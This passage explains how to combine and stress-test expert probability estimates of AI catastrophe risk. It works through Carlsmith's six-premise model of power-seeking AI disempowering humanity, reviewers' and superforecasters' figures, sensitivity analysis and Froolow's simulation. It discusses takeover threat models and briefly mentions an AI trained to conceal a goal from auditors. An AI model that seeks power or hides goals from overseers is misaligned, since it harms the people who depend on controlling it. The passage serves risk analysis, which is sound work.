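So far every combination has been an arithmetic mean, the ordinary kind of average. A simulation that picks one expert at random in each run has the same effect on the average risk. But some analysts prefer to average *odds*, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. They multiply the two experts' odds, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability:

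pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Bostrom's total of 0.513 corresponds to odds of 1.053, and Goertzel's 0.10 to odds of 0.111. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.342, which converts to a probability of 0.25. Applying the same rule within each condition gives a different answer:

| Rule, with equal weights | Within each condition | Whole experts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.26 | 0.31 |
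| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Averaging odds lowers one column and raises the other because it gives more influence to whichever expert's probability is further from 0.5. On human-given goals, that is Bostrom's 0.9 rather than Goertzel's 0.4, so the pooled figure rises from 0.65 to 0.71. The pooled total risk is lower than the arithmetic mean because Goertzel's 0.10 is the figure further from 0.5. An analyst who reports only that the experts had "equal weight" leaves out two decisions that move the result between 0.25 and 0.32.

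The choice of averaging method matters more when experts disagree about very small probabilities. If one expert puts a risk at 0.1 and another at 0.001, the arithmetic mean is about 0.05 and the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.01. If the second expert lowers her estimate to 0.00001, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, while the geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to how small the least worried expert's estimate is. A single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric result zero, even if every other expert thinks the risk is high.

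One argument for averaging odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst combines the experts' estimates before or after they account for new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Every expert should then triple their odds, which raises Bostrom's probability from 0.51 to 0.76 and Goertzel's from 0.10 to 0.25. Averaging the odds gives 0.51 in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 0.57 if the analyst combines the estimates first and 0.50 if the experts revise them first.

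Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the weights should change too. If the sign appears in 60% of cases where a catastrophe is coming and 20% of other cases, Bostrom's figure implied a 41% chance of seeing it and Goertzel's only 24%. Bostrom's weight should therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.63, and the arithmetic mean is then 0.57 whether the averaging is done before or after the update. This reply is convincing when the weights are branch weights and exactly one of the rival positions is true. It is less convincing when each expert has part of the truth, because there is then no single correct expert for the evidence to identify.

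Analysts sometimes average the ends of the experts' intervals, which can also make the panel look more certain than it is. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi give the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the true value. Averaging the full distributions instead keeps substantial probability on both experts' ranges.

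Averaging the ends of experts' intervals also performs badly in practice. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test on 33 professional studies that included some questions with known answers. In 18 of them, the averaged intervals missed the true values too often for chance to be a plausible explanation.

### Weights from questions with known answers

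Equal weights treat every expert as equally reliable, and the weights in the Bostrom–Goertzel model reflect the modelers' own judgment of the arguments. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from the late 1980s, bases the weights on performance instead. Alongside the questions under study, experts answer *seed questions* from their field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.

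For each seed question, an expert states three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If her uncertainty is accurate, the four bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, so with 20 questions the ideal count is 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst measures the departure from this ideal with

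T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The *calibration score* is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large by chance. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with intervals so wide that they were useless, so the model also measures *informativeness*. For each question, the analyst marks out a background range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, with 10% added on each side. The score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread across this range:

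I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the questions

Here rₖ is the fraction of the background range that bin k covers. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over that range scores zero, and narrower intervals score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration multiplied by her informativeness.

In an invented example, two experts answer 20 seed questions, and the second gives much narrower intervals:

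| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 98% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 2% |

Four of the 20 answers fell outside A's 90% intervals and eight fell outside B's, when each should have missed about two. B is twice as informative, but this does little to offset B's worse calibration, because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands while informativeness usually differs by much less. The model also gives no weight to experts who score below a cutoff, which the analyst sets wherever the combined panel scores best on the seed questions.

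### Does performance weighting work?

Experts vary in skill, and the model can use that variation. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel to test whether these differences were just luck. If they were, the reshuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. The real panels differed from them far more than chance would explain, so some experts were consistently better than others across the questions in a study.

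It is harder to establish whether weighting experts by skill improves the final estimates. In an early comparison, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this test used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. The test also measured success with the formula from Cooke's own model, calibration multiplied by informativeness.

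Colson and Cooke later avoided reusing questions by setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions in each study and testing them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, a result that would occur about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

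These tests still use the model's own formula. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so the loss from performance weighting is modest. Performance weighting had the advantage because it produced narrower intervals, which help only if an analyst thinks the extra precision is worth some loss of calibration.

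Some of the evidence does not depend on the formula. Colson and Cooke report that when Eggstaff and colleagues compared the panels' central estimates on questions held back from the weighting, the performance-weighted estimate was closer to the truth 74% of the time. That figure comes from 75 million predictions, but these come from splitting the same few dozen studies in different ways, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

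Other researchers got less favourable results when they removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Cooke argues that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a probability of 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert look better and quadruples her weight relative to the second's, so the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. If a head is removed instead, the panel gives the missing head the same low probability. The objection is sound, though it doesn't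 show how large the bias was in the published tests.

Another problem is that the calibration score treats each seed question as a separate test, even when the questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. A single unexpected event can then push many answers in the same direction, so the score can count one mistake many times. In his simulations, the standard score rejected as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

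In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. He also recalculated the experts' weights in 45 published studies, assuming that related questions had reduced the effective number of questions by a fifth to a half. In 29% to 44% of the studies, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts.

### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

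Suitable seed questions exist for some parts of an AI risk model. Specialists who estimate how much AI helps with a step of a cyberattack could first estimate how often particular AI systems solve a set of hacking tasks. Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated experts in a similar way.

The conditions in the Bostrom–Goertzel model are harder to test with seed questions. Researchers might train an AI system to conceal a goal and ask experts to predict how often auditors will discover it. An accurate prediction would show that an expert understands present systems and auditors, but not whether she understands a superintelligence that is trying to escape containment.

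Weights could also come from forecasters' records on near-term events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with proven records of accurate prediction) forecast long-run threats to humanity, including AI, and many shorter-run developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines the 169 participants' forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

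The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, however, specialists had given what actually happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. An analyst who used all 38 questions as seeds would therefore have little reason to prefer either group, while one who used only the AI questions would favour the specialists. But all four AI results reflect AI improving faster than most participants expected, so they may provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

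The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would therefore probably change the panel's average estimate of long-run risk very little, and it would not resolve a disagreement like the one between Bostrom and Goertzel.

The tournament may have been too weak a test to detect a relationship. Many of the 38 questions did little to separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a reason to combine forecasts even without a good basis for weighting them. The next group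 of questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

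## Varying one judgment at a time

When neither arguments nor track records settle a disagreement between experts, an analyst can still find out how much it affects the result. The simplest test is to change one input, keep the others fixed and recalculate. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI suits this test well because many other people have published probabilities for its premises.

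### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Its argument concerns "APS systems", which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research (advanced capability), make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and understand what they could do with power over people (strategic awareness).

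| Premise | Claim, given that the earlier premises are true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
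| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| Catastrophe | This loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 0.95 |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the AND rule applies:

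0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Secondary accounts don't always reproduce these inputs. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on formal models of AI risk, lists 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65, which multiply to 6.4%, but keeps the total of 5%.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He released the report in April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He gave no deadline, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the estimate for 2070.

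### The reviewers' probabilities

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report and published twelve of them. Ten reviewers gave definite numbers for the premises, although one left out the last. The table shows their answers as percentages:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
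| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
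| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |

Reviewers did not have to calculate their overall risk estimate from the probabilities they gave the premises. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities, for example, multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%.

The other two reviewers' estimates don't fit the table. An anonymous computer scientist mostly gave bounds, such as "much less than 1%" for disempowerment. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought 5% was much too low. He merged several premises into one and arrived at more than 77%.

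The reviewers disagree most about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Their estimates for alignment difficulty range from 0.1% to 80%. David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, wanted a better argument that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power. Ben Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

The reviewers' probabilities for disempowerment range from 0.5% to 95%. Much of their disagreement is about whether people would correct the problem after a serious failure. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected this to be relatively easy, partly because many AI systems would be competing and some could help. Kokotajlo doubted that humanity would respond adequately. The reviewers agree most closely on the last premise, which only one of them gave a probability below 70%.

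The last of these reviews dates from 2023, so the low figures for timelines in particular may no longer represent their authors' views.

Some forecasters have published only an overall probability. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section. Eleven forecasters then put the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. Because the group published no probabilities for the premises, readers can't tell which premises account for that spread.

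### A tornado chart

A tornado chart shows how far each input can move the result. The analyst draws one horizontal bar per input, from the result at the input's lowest value to the result at its highest. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

For Carlsmith's model, the analyst can start from his 5.1% and replace one premise at a time with the lowest and highest values from the ten reviewers. From top to bottom, the bars are:

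| Premise replaced | Lowest value | Resulting risk | Highest value | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 0.06% | 95% | 12.2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 0.01% | 80% | 10.3% |
| High-impact failures | 10% | 0.8% | 95% | 7.5% |
| Timelines | 10% | 0.8% | 90% | 7.1% |
| Incentives | 20% | 1.3% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 2.7% | 98% | 5.3% |

Every bar includes 5.1%. The bars for incentives and catastrophe lie almost entirely below that figure because Carlsmith's values for those two judgments are already high and can't rise much. Only a change to disempowerment or alignment difficulty can raise the risk above 10%.

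People revise these estimates one premise at a time. Rohin Shah wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that his inputs gave 3%, but that he had probably underestimated high-impact failures and would now say about 4%. In a model that multiplies its inputs, this means raising the probability of high-impact failures by about a third.

### Equal proportional effects

Carlsmith's model multiplies its inputs, as SaferAI's does, so the proportion by which a premise can change the risk estimate depends on the ratio of the premise's highest value to its lowest. Halving the probability for either timelines or catastrophe halves the estimate.

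For the ten reviewers, this ratio is 800 for alignment difficulty, 190 for disempowerment, 9.5 for high-impact failures, 9 for timelines, 4.5 for incentives and about 2 for catastrophe. Alignment difficulty has the largest ratio, although disempowerment had the longer bar. The bars measure percentage points, so the difference between a risk of 0.01% and one of 0.06% is barely visible on them, though it is large as a ratio. Percentage points are more useful for checking whether the risk exceeds 10%, and ratios are better for comparing it with another very small risk.

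Because the effects are proportional, an analyst can also trace the difference between two estimates exactly. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith compared his figures with those that the company Good Judgment had collected from superforecasters. The next table uses their median answers from May 2023, after they had discussed the questions:

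| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Effect on the risk | Carlsmith's total with only this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | × 1.23 | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | × 1.13 | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | × 1.45 | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | × 0.38 | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | × 0.125 | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | × 0.42 | 2.2% |

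The superforecasters' higher probabilities for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty would double Carlsmith's total. Their lower probabilities for the other premises would then divide the doubled total by about 49, to 0.2%. The disempowerment premise accounts for a factor of eight in that reduction. The superforecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%. It can differ from 0.2% because the median of the forecasters' individual products need not equal the product of their medians.

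Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat after seeing these results. The written arguments had not changed his view much, and he regarded the final premise as largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record matters less. Even if he kept his own 95% for that premise and adopted the superforecasters' answers for all the others, the estimated risk would still be only 0.5%.

### Break-even values

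An analyst can also work backwards from a target, such as a 10% risk, to the value an input would need. This is the input's break-even value:

break-even value = target / product of the other inputs

For alignment difficulty, the other five inputs multiply to 0.128, so the break-even value for a 10% risk is 0.10 / 0.128, or about 0.78. If the result for a premise is above 1, changing that premise alone cannot raise the risk to the target.

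| Premise | Carlsmith's value | Needed for a 10% risk | Needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.65 | impossible (1.27) | 0.13 |
| Incentives | 0.80 | impossible (1.56) | 0.16 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| High-impact failures | 0.65 | impossible (1.27) | 0.13 |
| Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Catastrophe | 0.95 | impossible (1.85) | 0.18 |

Setting the probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe to 100% would raise Carlsmith's total only to 5.4%. More debate about that premise could lower the estimate a great deal but hardly raise it.

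Unlike a tornado chart, this calculation doesn't require a range. The analyst first finds the threshold and then asks whether anyone has a good reason for an estimate beyond it. Three of the ten reviewers gave disempowerment a probability above 0.78, and one did so for alignment difficulty. In the other direction, Thorstad's answer for either premise alone would bring the risk below 1%, as would David Wallace's for timelines or the anonymous engineer's for high-impact failures.

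Break-even values also limit what could explain Carlsmith's later estimate. In his May 2022 note, he did not say which premises he had changed. If he changed only one, it must have been alignment difficulty or disempowerment. But he could also have reached 10% by raising each of the first five probabilities by about 14% in relative terms, or at most 12 percentage points each.

### Importance measures

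Nuclear analysts use importance measures to rank the parts of a system. These measures compare the present risk, R, with R(1), the risk if a given step is certain to happen, and R(0), the risk if it can't happen.

Birnbaum importance = R(1) − R(0)

risk achievement worth = R(1) / R

Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R(0)) / R

Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the risk changes with the step's probability. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would grow if the step became certain, and Fussell-Vesely importance, in this common form, is the share of the risk that would disappear if the step became impossible. Carlsmith's values give:

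| Premise | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.079 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Incentives | 0.064 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.128 | 2.50 | 1 |
| High-impact failures | 0.079 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Disempowerment | 0.128 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 0.054 | 1.05 | 1 |

Reducing the probability of disempowerment by one percentage point would lower the risk by about 0.13 points, compared with about 0.05 points for the same reduction in the probability of catastrophe.

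Fussell-Vesely importance can't rank these premises, because making any step in a pure AND chain impossible removes the whole risk. R(0) is therefore zero, and every step scores 1. The measure is more useful where there are alternative routes. In the simple hospital model, closing the email route lowers the risk from 0.088 to 0.040, so the route's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.55. Repairing the server flaw lowers the risk only to 0.060, so the flaw scores 0.32. Spreading the software still scores 1, because both routes depend on it.

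The other two measures do rank the steps of an AND chain, but they add little to what the inputs already show. For a step with probability *x*, Birnbaum importance is R / *x* and risk achievement worth is 1 / *x*, so both always rank the least likely step first. Neither accounts for how much the experts disagree. Disempowerment would still tie with alignment difficulty for first place if every reviewer had given it a probability of 40%.

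### Sensitivity in a Bayesian network

In Carlsmith's model, the risk is a straight-line function of each premise's probability. The same is true of an overall risk calculated from a Bayesian network if the analyst varies only one probability in its tables. The probability of each combination of outcomes is a product of table entries, one for each variable, so the varied number appears at most once in any product.

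The line becomes a curve when the analyst asks for a probability *given some evidence*. That probability is a fraction: the probability of the outcome and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Both parts are straight-line functions of the varied input *x*, which gives the one-way sensitivity function

f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* depend on the rest of the network. Running the network at two values of *x* is enough to find both lines.

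The hospital network from the first section, with its skilled and unskilled attackers, provides an example. Suppose the hospital discovers that a group has entered its network and wants to know how likely it is to lose its records. The analyst is unsure what share *s* of attacking groups are skilled. A skilled group gets in with probability 0.675 and an unskilled one with probability 0.145. Multiplying by the probabilities of the later steps gives

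P(records lost, given entry) = (0.2044s + 0.0116) / (0.53s + 0.145)

The probability is 0.08 if no groups are skilled and 0.16 if a tenth of them are. Raising the share by the same amount from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability only from 0.28 to 0.29, because a group that has already got in is probably skilled. An analyst who tested only small changes around 0.5 would conclude that the share of skilled groups hardly matters, which would be wrong if the true share were close to zero.

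The formula also gives break-even values. The probability of losing the records after entry passes 20% when the share of skilled groups reaches about 0.18. If the experts' estimates of this share all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, their disagreement doesn't affect whether the probability exceeds 20%.

### What these tests miss

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland (2022) estimated the risk at 30%, even though he thought the way Carlsmith's report breaks down the risk pushes estimates too low. He changed the probabilities of four of Carlsmith's premises. Made separately, the changes would raise Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate by 0.6 percentage points for incentives, 4.5 for alignment difficulty, 2.0 for high-impact failures and 5.1 for disempowerment. Adding all four increases to 5.1% gives about 17%, well short of Lifland's 30%.

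The missing 13 points come from interactions, because each increase multiplies a risk that the other increases have already raised. If an analyst multiplies one input by *k* and another by *m*, the combined change exceeds the sum of the separate changes by

R × (k − 1) × (m − 1)

This extra term is small when the changes are small, but several reviewers would double or halve Carlsmith's probabilities. Changing one premise at a time, as the tornado chart does, never raises the estimate above 12.2%, but using the highest reviewer value for every premise at once gives 57%.

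Several probabilities could plausibly change a lot together, because the same belief can affect more than one premise. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to act as warnings before a trillion-dollar one. Someone who thinks governments and companies would ignore such warnings has a reason to assign higher probabilities to both high-impact failures and disempowerment. Using Lifland's 90% for high-impact failures gives a risk of 7.1%, using Lifland's 80% for disempowerment gives 10.3%, and using both gives 14.2%. Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high estimates for all the premises, and he also tried a simulation that sampled from ranges.

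The ranking of the premises is also only as good as the ranges behind it. The next table gives the ratio of the highest to the lowest value for the ten reviewers, for the same group without Thorstad, and for the 21 superforecasters when they first answered alone:

| Premise | Ten reviewers | Without Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Incentives | 4.5 | 1.8 | 5 |
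| Alignment difficulty | 800 | 5.3 | 20 |
| High-impact failures | 9.5 | 9.5 | 100,000 |
| Disempowerment | 190 | 4.8 | unlimited (lowest answer 0.0%) |
| Catastrophe | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |

Leaving out one reviewer, Thorstad, moves alignment difficulty from first to third in the ranking of premises. Among the superforecasters it ranks fourth, while catastrophe, the premise on which the reviewers were closest, rises to third. Leaving out Thorstad changes the tornado chart less, since disempowerment and alignment difficulty still have the longest bars. Other reviewers set the upper ends of those bars, and the lowest remaining estimates still bring the risk down to 2.6% for disempowerment and 1.9% for alignment difficulty.

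Using the same range for every premise doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then doesn't reflect how much anyone knows about the premises. If the analyst varies each probability by 10% of its value, all the bars are the same length, except that the bar for catastrophe is slightly shorter because its probability can't exceed 1. If the analyst instead varies each by 10 percentage points, alignment difficulty and disempowerment come first because their starting values are the lowest.

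## Varying all the judgments together

Carlsmith's model gives a risk of 57% when every premise has the highest probability that any reviewer gave it, but no reviewer held all those views at once. To judge how likely such a combination is, an analyst has to vary all the inputs together and see how often each result occurs. Analysts usually do this with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random thousands of times. The results depend on the range of each input and on whether the inputs tend to be high or low together.

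### How the simulation works

1. Choose a distribution for each input, such as the Beta curve that SaferAI fits to an expert's best guess and interval.
2. Decide which inputs should vary together, and how strongly.
3. Draw one random value for each input from its distribution.
4. Put these values into the model and calculate the risk as if they were certain.
5. Record the result, then repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
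6. Sort the recorded results and read off the mean, the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of results above any limit of interest.

Murray and colleagues use a single loop of this kind. Each pass calculates a probability of success instead of simulating an attack, so the spread of the results reflects only epistemic uncertainty. An analyst could also show chance variation by putting a second loop inside the first. The outer loop would draw the probabilities, and the inner loop would use them to simulate whether individual attacks succeed. Murray and colleagues mention this extension but leave it out to keep their procedure simple.

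### Three uncertain steps

In an invented example, a harm requires three steps, and the analyst thinks the probability of each step is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. If the value for one step reveals nothing about the others, a simulation will produce four different results:

| Steps with the high value | Share of draws | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
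| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, but half the draws fall below 1%. Almost three quarters of the mean comes from the one in eight draws where all three values are high.

A simulation only approximates this mean. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws. With 5,000 draws, that is 0.23 / √5,000, or about 0.3 percentage points. More draws would reduce this error but not the analyst's uncertainty about the three steps.

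Now suppose one unresolved question determines all three values, so they are either all 0.9 or all 0.1. The risk is then equally likely to be 72.9% or 0.1%, with a mean of 36.5%. The mean risk has almost tripled, although each step's possible values and their probabilities are unchanged.

The algebra for two inputs, X and Y, explains both results. When the inputs are independent, the chance of drawing a particular pair of values is P(x) × P(y), so the sum over all pairs splits into two separate sums:

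mean of XY = Σ Σ xy P(x) P(y) = (Σ x P(x)) × (Σ y P(y)) = mean of X × mean of Y

Further independent inputs multiply in the same way. In the example, the mean risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, the same as if each probability were exactly 0.5, so spread alone does not lower the expected risk. If the possible values were 0.4 and 0.6, the mean would still be 12.5%, but no draw would fall below 6.4%. Widening the values to 0.1 and 0.9 produces many very low results and a few very high ones, which still average 12.5%.

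When the inputs are not independent, the formula gains a term:

mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is the average of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y). It is positive when high values of one input tend to occur with high values of the other. Positive correlation therefore raises the expected risk, and negative correlation lowers it. If two steps always take opposite values, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, their joint probability is 9%, compared with an average of 25% if each step independently has an equal chance of taking either value.

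Most real cases lie between complete independence and perfect correlation. If the analyst uses a single draw for all three steps with probability *q*, and separate draws otherwise, the mean risk is 0.125 + 0.24*q*. The correlation between any two steps is also *q*, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a mean risk of 24.5%, about twice the 12.5% under independence.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) uses a simulation to argue that the risk of catastrophe is probably much lower than most people worried about AI believe. Froolow, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the risk from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 15% if AGI is built, and said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its priorities.

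Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He asked for probabilities on the assumption that AGI exists, so he dropped Carlsmith's premise about timelines. He also added a question to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AI to cause a catastrophe. Each answer assumes that the earlier statements are true:

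| Statement | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI encounters inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
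| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Respondents' direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds, so Froolow first changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

He then simulated the risk 5,000 times. In each run, the program picked one answer at random for each question and multiplied the six answers, so a single run could combine the views of six people. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow presented 1.6% as his best estimate, which he got by taking the geometric mean of the odds across all runs and converting it to a probability. But he put more emphasis on the distribution, and claimed that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

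He explains that this happens because high answers can't compensate for low ones in a chain of probabilities. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and answering 100% to the last question doesn't raise it. Anyone who expects a high draw to cancel a low one will therefore underestimate how often the product is tiny.

Froolow also checked the simulation by running it with other inputs. When he used only the self-described experts' answers, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of runs fell below 3%. When he used Carlsmith's own probabilities, each shifted by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's total. This is good evidence that the program doesn't create a spread when the inputs hardly vary, but it doesn't test whether the six answers should have been drawn separately.

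### Which average to use

The survey supports very different totals, depending on how the analyst combines the answers. Froolow calculated all of the following, some of them in reply to readers:

| Treatment of the answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each question by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each question by arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Simulate with separate draws, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
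| Simulate with separate draws, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The estimate falls from 18.7% to 9.7% because the method of averaging the answers has changed, and from 9.7% to 1.6% because the method of summarising the runs has changed. The arithmetic means multiply to 9.7%, and the simulation's arithmetic mean is practically the same, as it must be when the inputs are independent. The table therefore doesn't support Froolow's description of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account.

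Several readers objected that the arithmetic mean is the correct summary. If each run represents a world we might be in, the overall probability of catastrophe is the average of the risks in those worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. One reader noted that 7.6% of the runs had a risk above 35%. Those runs alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so the total can't be 1.6%.

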